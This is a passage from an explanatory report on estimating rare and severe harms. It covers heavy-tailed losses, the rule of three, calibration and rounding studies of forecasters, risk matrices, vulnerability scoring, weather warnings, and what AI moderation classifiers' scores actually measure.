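| Share of the total cost from the worst 1% of incidents | 37% | 75% |

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of harm, and the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2). Two analysts who agree about the typical incident can therefore differ twelvefold on expected harm because they disagree about the tail.

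Past incidents may not resolve the disagreement. A record of 100 incidents has a 37% chance of containing none from the worst 1%. In the wider distribution, a record without any of these would average about $23 million, a quarter of the true figure.

AI losses may be this skewed or worse. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, incidents per unit of AI use seem to be falling while the largest single-incident losses seem to be rising. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes catastrophic risk modelling as the study of distributions in which rare extremes dominate the total. In the most skewed of these distributions, insurers can't protect themselves by selling more policies, because one loss can exceed all the others combined.

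### Randomness and ignorance

A probability can also hide how much anyone knows. In Paté-Cornell's example, each face of a die known to be fair has a probability of 1/6, and the only uncertainty is the randomness of the throw. If the die may be loaded, there is also uncertainty from ignorance, because nobody knows the probabilities themselves.

Suppose two kinds of cyberattack each have an estimated 5% chance of success. The first estimate comes from 1,000 past attempts, of which 50 succeeded. The second is a guess by an expert who thinks there is a 90% chance that the method never works and a 10% chance that it works half the time. If a successful attack of either kind does the same damage, the expected harm from a single attempt is the same for both.

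The estimates differ once there is a second attempt. The chance that both attempts succeed is 1 in 400 for the first kind of attack (0.05 × 0.05) but 1 in 40 for the second (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5). Testing is also far more informative for the second kind. Ten failed trials would cut the expert's estimate from 5% to about 1 in 18,000 but would barely change an estimate based on 1,000 attempts.

Many numbers about AI risk are closer to expert guesses than to measurements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected 272 experts' probability distributions for the severity of AI risks and describes the averages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

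### Ranges, and the need to choose

One way to show ignorance is to give a range. In the theory of imprecise probability, a person's opinion can be a set of probabilities, such as everything from 1% to 8%. Proponents argue that weak evidence doesn't favour 4% over 5%, so choosing either would be arbitrary. The economist Frank Knight set apart cases in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think the situation with frontier AI is worse, because nobody can even list the events.

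The usual reply is that someone still has to decide. In the earlier moderation example, a harmful message does 1,000 units of damage and blocking does 50, so the threshold is 5%. If the range is 6–20%, blocking is right whichever value is true, and nobody needs a more exact figure. If it is 1–8%, the moderator needs another rule, and reasonable rules disagree:

- Minimising the worst expected loss favours blocking, which costs 50, while allowing the message could cost 80.
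- Minimising the worst regret favours allowing. At 8%, allowing costs 30 more than blocking would have. At 1%, blocking costs 40 more than allowing would have.

Either way, the moderator acts as if the probability were above or below 5%. Kaplan and Garrick go further and argue that people need probabilities precisely when data are scarce, because the purpose of probability is to express incomplete knowledge.

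They also suggest a way to keep both kinds of information. Analysts can treat the frequency of an accident as unknown and give a probability distribution for it, which produces a family of risk curves instead of one. For example, an analyst might be 50% confident that an accident happens less than once in 10,000 years and 90% confident that it happens less than once in 1,000 years. The mean of the distribution is enough for a single decision about expected harm, and the spread shows whether more research could change that decision. This seems better than a bare range, although the distribution may be little more than a guess.

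### How many observations a rare harm needs

Checking calibration for rare harms takes very many cases. If each trial has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so if n trials cause no harm, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for p is about 3/n.

This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths in their series of operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

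To support a claim that harm occurs less than once in 1,000 trials, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* gives the corresponding numbers for several claims about software:

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
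| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

By the same rule, supporting the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours would take 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of nonstop flying by one aircraft.

The 3,000 clean trials support only an upper limit on the true rate, which could be 1 in 2,000 or 1 in a million. Measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about 20% would require roughly 100 harmful events, and so about 100,000 trials.

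Small tests are even less informative about rare harms. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing language models, has 520 prompts, so a clean result, with no harmful responses, leaves an upper bound of about 0.57% on the harm rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a clean result has a probability of 59% if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and 77% if it is 1 in 2,000, so it does little to distinguish the two rates. The same 520 prompts are quite informative about a harm that occurs 1% of the time, because they would normally produce about five cases.

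All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument from two decades earlier that nobody could demonstrate failure rates near one in a billion before putting software into service. Cheaper computing had since made much longer tests possible, but the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the method of recognising a failure could be trusted.

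### An upper bound is not an estimate

An expected-harm calculation can mislead when it uses the upper bound as a cautious estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give an example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. An established dye for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's rate. Someone who used that bound as the estimate would reject the new dye even though it had caused no serious reactions.

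The authors instead begin with a prior, a distribution describing their beliefs before seeing the data. Its mean is the old dye's 0.15%, and it gives a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the mean falls to 0.022%. But this estimate depends heavily on the prior. If the prior had the same mean but as much weight as data from 5,000 patients, the estimate would still be about 0.145%.

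Their second example is the newborn daughter of one of the authors, the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as a cautious estimate of the test's false-positive rate made the danger to her look smaller. It gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3% using the mean of a distribution informed by medical experts.

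### What people can check instead

When a harm is too rare to count, researchers can look for related evidence. For example, they can score forecasters on more common events and give more weight to those who are well calibrated. This identifies people who are generally overconfident, but it is a weak test of their smallest probabilities. If an event's true probability is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who says zero has an expected Brier score only 0.000002 worse than one who gives the correct figure, on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2.

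Another approach is to measure each step that leads to harm. If an attack needs three steps and each succeeds one time in ten, a few hundred trials per step give a fair estimate of each rate. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds one time in 1,000. But if attackers who manage the first step nearly always manage the others, the true figure could be close to one in ten. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) uses intermediate milestones to bound rare failures by AI agents, but it can give guarantees only under an explicit model of how failures happen. It also describes an earlier result about systems that fail only when every component fails. For these systems, testing the components separately is no better than testing the whole system if the components' failures can depend on one another in any way.

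Near misses are useful for checking harm estimates because they are more common than disasters. Paté-Cornell recounts that several preceded BP's 2010 accident in the Gulf of Mexico, but the crew ignored them and took comfort that the well had not yet failed catastrophically. However, someone has to judge how near each miss was, and the crew's error shows how easily people can mistake a near miss for proof that the safeguards work.

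Testers can also get more information from each trial. Kaur imagines a skilled testing campaign that would draw out harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that found no harmful behaviour would then be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts are for distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative, and finding the real ones would require models already known to be dangerous or acceptable.

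Finally, a model of AI misuse may predict changes that are large enough to see. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that data on harm from AI are too scarce to validate most risk models. But if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no change, its builders know the model needs fixing. This check works better for frequent cybercrime than for rare catastrophes, because even after thirty years without a particular kind of attack, the upper bound on its annual probability would still be about 10%.

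### Harms nobody listed

An expected-harm figure includes only the outcomes that someone thought of. Critics made this complaint about a 1970s American study of nuclear reactor safety. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that it was a fair point about risk analysis, but not that it was a reason to avoid building reactors, because every alternative also has unlisted dangers. They proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing in it had happened yet.

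After 50 years without an unlisted disaster, the rule of three puts the chance of one at no more than about 6% a year. The expected harm could still be almost anything, because nobody knows how bad the disaster would be.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a more precise method for AI tests, which calculates an upper bound on the total probability of all behaviours not yet seen in testing. The bound remains valid even if testers check it after every output and use it to decide when to stop, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound. This method, too, covers only how often new behaviours will appear, not how harmful they will be.

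People have to imagine harmful events to learn how severe they could be. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probabilities and losses. They base this on an exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. This could reduce the number of harms that nobody has imagined, but nobody can tell how many would remain.

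### False precision

Very small probabilities have a further problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

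Suppose a report argues that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, those two chances multiply to one in a million. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument.

An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. Another study found errors, mostly in rounding and transcription, in about 11% of the statistical results it sampled from two leading journals.

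If the argument behind a one-in-a-billion estimate is flawed, the true probability may be just as likely to be lower as higher, but it could be higher by far more, because it can't fall below zero. A second, independent argument does help, since both would have to be flawed for the danger to remain hidden.

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is an extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper argues that how low anyone can put the risk depends mostly on the chance of an error in the safety assessment.

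The same correction gives different expected harms for the two risks that began this section. With the same two 1-in-1,000 guesses, the 1-in-100-million chance of a billion deaths becomes about 1 in a million, and the expected harm rises from 10 deaths to about 1,010. The expected harm from the 1-in-10 chance of 100 deaths stays at almost exactly 10. The figure of 1,010 is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, and reducing either guess tenfold would lower it to about 110.

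## Do people decide better with numbers or with levels?

A probability can give more information than a level but still lead to a worse decision, because the person who makes the estimate may be overconfident or the person who reads it may misunderstand it. Intelligence agencies, disaster planners, software security teams and weather forecasters have used both probabilities and levels, and researchers have measured some of the results.

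### What rounding costs a forecaster

US intelligence agencies describe probability with phrases grouped into seven categories, from "remote" to "almost certain". If analysts can't make finer distinctions than that, exact percentages add nothing. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether forecasters can, using 888,328 forecasts made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. The 1,832 volunteers gave percentages for 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

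The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a category and measured how much worse its Brier score became. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast between 67% and 100% became 83.3%. The table shows the average increase in the score, where a higher score means less accuracy. (These Brier scores run from 0 to 1, half the original scale.)

| Forecasters | Score before rounding | Seven official categories | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
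|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most accuracy. Their percentage losses were large partly because their errors were small to begin with. Someone who gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. With two categories, the 2% becomes 25% and the score becomes 0.0625, more than 150 times as high. A few questions like this can greatly raise the average loss. The median loss for superforecasters with two categories was lower, at 142%.

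The official categories did much better than seven equal ones because they are narrow at the ends of the scale, where "remote" covers only 1–5%. Switching from the equal categories to the official ones cut superforecasters' average loss from 40% to 6% without adding any categories.

The researchers estimated how many categories a forecaster can use by finding the smallest number at which rounding no longer caused a detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed about 11, while the paper's statistical model implies fewer than four for a typical forecaster outside that group. Part of this gap may come from the method, because small losses are easier to detect in people who make more forecasts. An hour of probability training and working in a team each raised the number, but education and skill with numbers made no clear difference.

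Forecasts of unlikely events are the most relevant to AI safety. When superforecasters gave a probability below about 15%, rounding it to 7% made their score on the median question 32% worse. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding slightly improved the median score but made the average worse. Fine distinctions between small probabilities therefore made superforecasters more accurate, but it is unclear whether they helped forecasters in general.

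The tournament didn't randomly assign people to use words or percentages, so the study measures only the loss from rounding forecasts that people had already made as numbers. The loss in practice could be larger, since a reader who sees "likely" may not think of the midpoint of its range. It could also be smaller if using words makes forecasters less overconfident.

### Overconfidence in words and in numbers

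Professionals can be badly overconfident whether they use numbers or levels. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time.

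The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, better than 68% of the officials. They had poor calibration but did have discrimination, which is useful knowledge, because the statements they rated as more probable were true more often.

Participants randomly chosen to answer with the intelligence agencies' phrases instead of percentages were overconfident too. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

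An earlier experiment suggests that numbers can make overconfidence worse. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) put 35 questions to 208 national security officials and 1,561 online workers, who answered either in percentages or by choosing from seven phrases. Those who used percentages were more overconfident, especially the least accurate people. One possible reason is that someone with a little doubt may lower their answer from 100% to 95%. With phrases, the same person might choose "very likely", which covers probabilities as low as 80%.

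Training can reduce overconfidence, at least briefly. In the 2025 study, some participants first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who read nothing, and nearly all of the gain came from giving less extreme answers. A score of 0.274 is still worse than answering 50% every time. Each person took only one survey, so the study didn't measure how long the improvement lasted.

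The wording of a question also affects the answer. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions their sum averaged 110%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false. If the same bias affects AI evaluators, those asked how likely a model is to be dangerous will give a higher estimate of danger than those asked how likely it is to be safe.

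### How people read words and matrices

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance". Its author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

Experts also disagree about what such phrases mean. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, cite the phrase "serious possibility", which different intelligence analysts have taken to mean anything from 20% to 80%. Official definitions only partly solve the problem. In a 24-country study reported in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that members of the public read the UN climate panel's probability phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the number range beside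 each phrase brought their readings closer to the official meaning.

Risk matrices can mislead readers in a similar way. The UK's National Risk Register, a public list of the main dangers facing the country, has used a matrix with likelihood levels numbered 1 to 5. Each level is about five times as likely as the one before:

| Level | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
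| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

On a logarithmic scale like this, labels numbered 1 to 5 hide how unequal the steps are. Suppose one flood defence cuts a risk from 10% to 2%, and another cuts an equally damaging risk from 0.5% to 0.1%. Each lowers its risk by one level, but the first removes 8 percentage points of risk and the second only 0.4.

Sutherland and colleagues tested how well members of the British public understand risk matrices in two randomised experiments. In the first, 1,426 people saw two flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which one had fallen the most. The average score was 7.75 with the growing cells, 7.60 with the standard matrix, 7.21 with the text and 7.20 with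 the square cells. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, and its advantage was small.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels. Some people saw the usual labels, 1 to 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times as large as the last. The average score was 7.61 with the usual labels and 10.39 with the larger numbers. People who saw the larger numbers still scored higher when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading the ratio directly from the labels.

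Scores also improved without a matrix. Among people who read text with a separate key, the average score rose from 7.23 with the usual labels to 10.91 with the larger numbers, so most of the benefit seems to have come from labels that showed the true ratios. People still got more than a third of the comparisons wrong. Each matrix showed only one or two risks, which is simpler than most real uses, and most participants had never used a matrix before.

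Colour can introduce another bias. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu, describes later trials in which people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use risk matrices at work, showed the strongest bias. The leaflet recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. It doesn't give the size of the effect, so it is hard to judge how much the bias matters in practice. But a team that has to report fewer red risks has an incentive to choose a small improvement that turns a red cell yellow over a much larger one that leaves it red.

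### How numbers change choices

Some intelligence officials have avoided percentages because they fear that exact figures will make a guess look scientific and encourage leaders to take risks. Friedman and colleagues (2017) tested this fear with fictional decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to read the probabilities either as phrases or as percentages from the middle of each phrase's range. In one version of the hostage story, the hostages were either "likely" or 65% likely to be at the suspected location. Participants then rated their support for the mission and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

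Percentages made people more cautious, although the effect varied between groups:

- Among 1,458 online workers, average support for action was 0.45 points lower with percentages.
- Among 208 officials at the National War College, it was only 0.10 points lower, which could easily be chance.
- A second group of 199 officers and officials read only the hostage story with the 65% estimate. Percentages lowered their support from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised their support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11.

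Perhaps "likely" makes it easier to forget the 35% chance that the hostages are somewhere else. Confusion is a less convincing explanation, because people who saw percentages felt no less confident in their choices. But the stories had no outcomes, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the more cautious choices were better.

Experiments with weather forecasts can test whether numbers improve decisions, because the researchers know the costs and the outcomes. In work published in 2012, the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked students to decide each night whether to treat roads against ice. Treatment cost $1,000 of play money, and a freeze on an untreated road cost $6,000, so treatment was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above one in six. Students who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a predicted temperature. They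 also trusted the forecast more, even when its temperatures were less accurate.

In a 2015 follow-up, LeClerc and Joslyn gave students advice on whether to treat the road. Such advice is closer to a warning level than to a number. Slightly reducing false alarms did little to improve the students' decisions. Adding the probability made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. This is good evidence for showing a number beside a recommendation, at least when people know their costs and get regular feedback, as these students did.

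### Which software flaws to fix first

Security teams can't fix every known software flaw at once, and attackers use only a small share of them. For years, many teams set priorities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more counts as high or critical. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead uses data on past attacks to estimate the probability that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days.

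The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which maintains both systems, compared them on flaws known by October 2023 and attacks seen over the following month:

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws caught | Flaws fixed for each exploited one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 25 |
| Fix everything with an EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 1.5 |

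The probability rule took about a twentieth as much work as the severity rule, but it missed 37% of exploited flaws, compared with 18% for the severity rule. A team that could not accept that many misses could lower the 10% threshold and fix more flaws.

The comparison counts attacks, which favours EPSS because EPSS tries to predict them, whereas CVSS describes how bad a flaw is and was never meant to predict attacks. Neither measures expected harm, so a team still has to combine the probability of an attack with the damage it would do to the team's own systems. A flaw with a 20% chance of exploitation on a test machine may matter less than one with a 2% chance on a hospital's main server. The attack data are also incomplete because sensors miss some attacks.

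In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a different solution, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). They objected that CVSS turns ordered categories into numbers and combines them with a formula that nobody has properly justified, and that a team can't tell from the score what to do. SSVC replaces the score with a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next step. The questions cover whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether attackers could automate the attack, and how an attack would affect safety and the organisation's work. The result is a decision to defer the fix, schedule it, bring it forward or make it immediately.

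A decision tree has advantages over a severity score. It shows the reasons for each decision, and a hospital and a software supplier can use different trees because their stakes differ. It also works when no reliable probability is available. But someone still has to set the tree's thresholds, such as how much exposure is too much, and each answer discards information as any other level does. Teams can also use an EPSS probability to answer one of the tree's questions.

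### Weather warnings that forecasters can check

Public warnings usually have to be simple, so weather agencies issue colours even when they have detailed probabilities. But a colour with a vague definition is hard to check afterwards. Taggart and Wilke note that the UK Met Office reviews its warnings subjectively, and that a recent attempt at a more objective method ran into difficulties.

Their scheme, described earlier, gives every border a number and scores each warning by its misses and false alarms. They tested the scoring on a million simulated days of heat warnings, with imaginary forecasters who differed in what they knew and how well they followed the rules. The forecaster with good information and the correct probability thresholds scored best. Two others with the same information used thresholds that were too low or too high and scored worse. Both still beat a forecaster who followed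 the rules exactly but knew only the seasonal pattern, so in this simulation better information improved scores more than exact thresholds did.

They also applied the scheme to Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which brought extreme rain to Queensland, Australia, in December 2023. On the morning of 17 December, a single high-resolution forecast predicted 57 mm of rain for the city of Cairns. A set of 51 forecasts from the same weather centre implied a 15% chance of more than 415 mm, enough for an orange warning. Cairns received 370 mm.

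Across 177 rain gauges, that morning's warnings from the 51 forecasts scored better than a policy of never warning. Warnings from the single forecast scored worse than never warning under all but one of the weightings tested. This was only one storm, and all the forecasts missed most of the heavy rain on another stretch of coast. Still, the example shows that an agency can give the public a simple colour while keeping the probabilities it needs to check its own work.

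### What carries over to AI

The evidence about how people read scales probably applies best to AI safety, because it doesn't depend on how often harm occurs. If each level of an AI severity scale stands for ten times as much harm as the one below, labels such as 1, 10 and 100 should be easier to compare than 1, 2 and 3. Printing a number range beside a phrase such as "very low risk", the kind of verdict AI companies give on their models, should also help readers.

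Evidence about accuracy is harder to transfer to AI safety, because most of these fields observe outcomes frequently. EPSS can draw on thousands of exploited flaws, and a weather centre gets a new result every day. Content moderation involves just as many decisions, but moderators seldom find out what a user did after reading a response, and when a message is blocked, no one can see what would have happened otherwise. For the most serious harms from AI, there may be no past cases.

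The officials in the 2025 survey are a closer comparison for people who judge whether a model is dangerous, since both groups make important judgements with little feedback. Their results are a reason to distrust confident verdicts in either words or numbers. Most of the survey questions were about existing facts, so the researchers could score them at once. AI evaluators could practise with similarly quick feedback by predicting test results before running the tests, although good calibration on those predictions might not extend to rare catastrophes.

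We can't tell from these experiments whether people can distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. About three-quarters of the forecasts in the rounding study by Friedman and colleagues were multiples of five percentage points, and the lowest level in the British matrix covered everything below 1 in 500. The advantage of the superforecasters' small probabilities is encouraging, but it was measured on questions that closed after an average of 76 days.

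Numbers could make people either more or less cautious. In the hostage story, the risky choice was to act, and percentages made people more willing to wait. A company deciding whether to release a model faces a similar choice, so a number might make it more careful. But when the proposed action is a precaution, such as delaying a release or shutting down a service, a 10% chance of serious harm might seem a weaker reason to act than the words "high risk", even when the expected harm easily justifies the precaution.

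## What do moderation classifiers report: confidence, severity or expected harm?

The rule of acting when p × L exceeds C requires the probability that harm follows (p) and the size of that harm (L). Moderation classifiers produce a number or a level for every message they check, but most of them measure something else.

### How a guard model produces a score

A guard model is a language model that developers have trained to judge whether a prompt or a response is unsafe. Like other language models, it gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual way to get a score from this. They take the logits for the two label words, ignore every other token, and calculate

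P(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe)),

where z is the logit. If "unsafe" has a logit of 5.2 and "safe" has one of 3.0, the score is 0.90.

A moderation classifier is trained to predict the labels, safe or unsafe, that people or other models have given to examples under a written policy. A score of 0.90 therefore means, at best, a 90% chance that a labeller would call the message unsafe. A crude insult that clearly breaks the policy might score 0.99, while an ambiguous question about a dangerous pathogen might score 0.30. Neither score measures how likely anyone is to get hurt, or how badly.

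The score can also depend on things that have little to do with the content. Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models. The first version gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the input was a blank space and 18.2% when it was the single word "unsafe". They also had Llama Guard 3 classify blank responses, which can't harm anyone. The average probability of "safe" was 62.9% when the user's question was safe and 16.4% when it was unsafe, so the score for a response may partly reflect the safety of the question.

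### What the products measure

The table compares five products. Its sources are OpenAI's *Moderation*, documentation from Microsoft, Google and Google Cloud, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) by Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Product | Output | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | A score from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories | Confidence that the content belongs in the category |
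| Microsoft Foundry guardrails | Safe, low, medium or high in each of four main harm categories | Severity of the content |
| Gemini API | Negligible, low, medium or high | Probability that the content is unsafe |
| Gemini through Google Cloud | Two scores from 0 to 1, each also given as a level | Probability and severity, separately |
| Qwen3Guard | Safe, controversial or unsafe | How widely people would consider the content harmful |

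OpenAI illustrates its scores with a frame from a war film, which gets 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The 0.86 indicates fairly high confidence that the frame contains violence, not that the violence is severe. The separate categories for graphic violence and threatening harassment do give some information about severity.

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced that the model's scores now more accurately represented the probability that content violates the relevant policies. If so, developers could use the scores as probabilities, but they can't easily check this claim. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) evaluates the model by how well its scores rank violating content above other content, with results ranging from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content. Halving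 every score would not change these results, because the order would stay the same. OpenAI also warns in its guide that developers who set their own thresholds may have to recalibrate them when it upgrades the model.

Microsoft's levels describe the severity of the text, not of what might follow from it. In the violence category, instructions for a violent act that could cause mass harm are medium, while terrorist propaganda is high. Someone ranking the two by likely damage might well reverse them. Microsoft's *Public Preview* of an earlier version numbered the four levels 0, 2, 4 and 6, but nothing in the definitions supports treating high as three times as bad as low. The current documentation calls the "low" threshold the least restrictive setting and the "high" threshold the most restrictive, which appears to be backwards, since the low threshold flags the most content.

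By default, Google Cloud's programming interface blocks a response if *either* its probability of being harmful or its severity reaches the chosen level. Google Cloud's web console and the Gemini API use only probability. With a "medium" threshold, a response with a low probability of being harmful but a high severity would therefore be blocked through the programming interface and allowed through the console. The filters are off by default for recent models in the programming interface, the console and the Gemini API.

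Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", is the furthest from a measure of severity, although the developers call all three labels severity levels. They define it as content whose harmfulness depends on context or might be judged differently under different applications' policies. To find examples, they trained a stricter and a looser model on different mixtures of safe and unsafe content, and labelled an item controversial when the two models disagreed. This method finds borderline cases rather than moderately harmful ones, so an ambiguous request could be labelled controversial even if a helpful answer might kill someone.

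A developer can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The better choice varies a lot between benchmarks. These results are for the largest version and use the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that get flagged:

| Benchmark of user prompts | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
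| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average over seven English benchmarks | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The developers report an average of 90.0, calculated using the better mode for each benchmark. A company would have to know in advance which mode suited its policy. Still, the middle label is useful because it lets companies with different policies use the same model.

### Does confidence rise with severity?

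A score meant as confidence might still be higher for worse content. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a scale of four harm levels, plus a level 0 for safe responses. The levels are defined separately for each of 11 topics, including weapons, self-harm and privacy. For invasion of privacy, a response that only discusses the subject is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3, and instructions that someone could act on immediately are level 4.

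Their test set has 988 responses with human-checked severity labels. To see whether the definitions were clear, the researchers had at least three people independently label each of 200 samples. Agreement was 0.53 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.67 on a measure that penalises disagreements between neighbouring levels less than those between distant levels, so many of the disagreements were probably small. Agreement between the final label and a randomly chosen annotator's label was 0.57. These figures are respectable for moderation, where people often disagree even about whether something is safe, but this level of disagreement limits how precisely any model could learn the levels.

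The researchers then measured how often guard models flagged the harmful responses at each level. BingoGuard is their own model, WildGuard and MD-Judge are other guard models, and GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| MD-Judge | 17.2% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
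| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

Most models detected level 3 and 4 responses much more often than milder ones. Detection rates for level 1 were very low, but some of those misses may not be errors, because many policies would allow the responses. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard missed a slightly larger share of responses at level 4, where misses matter most, than at level 3. If each level were ten times as harmful as the one below and a company saw equal numbers of each, Llama Guard 3 would miss 1.7 times as many responses as BingoGuard, and the total harm from those responses would be nearly seven times as great.

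Yin and colleagues also looked at the probability that classifiers assigned to the token "unsafe" when a response was in fact unsafe. For Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, the average probability didn't rise steadily with severity. BingoGuard's rose more steadily, but both it and Llama Guard 3 averaged above 0.9 at every severity level, which leaves little room to tell a mild violation from a serious one.

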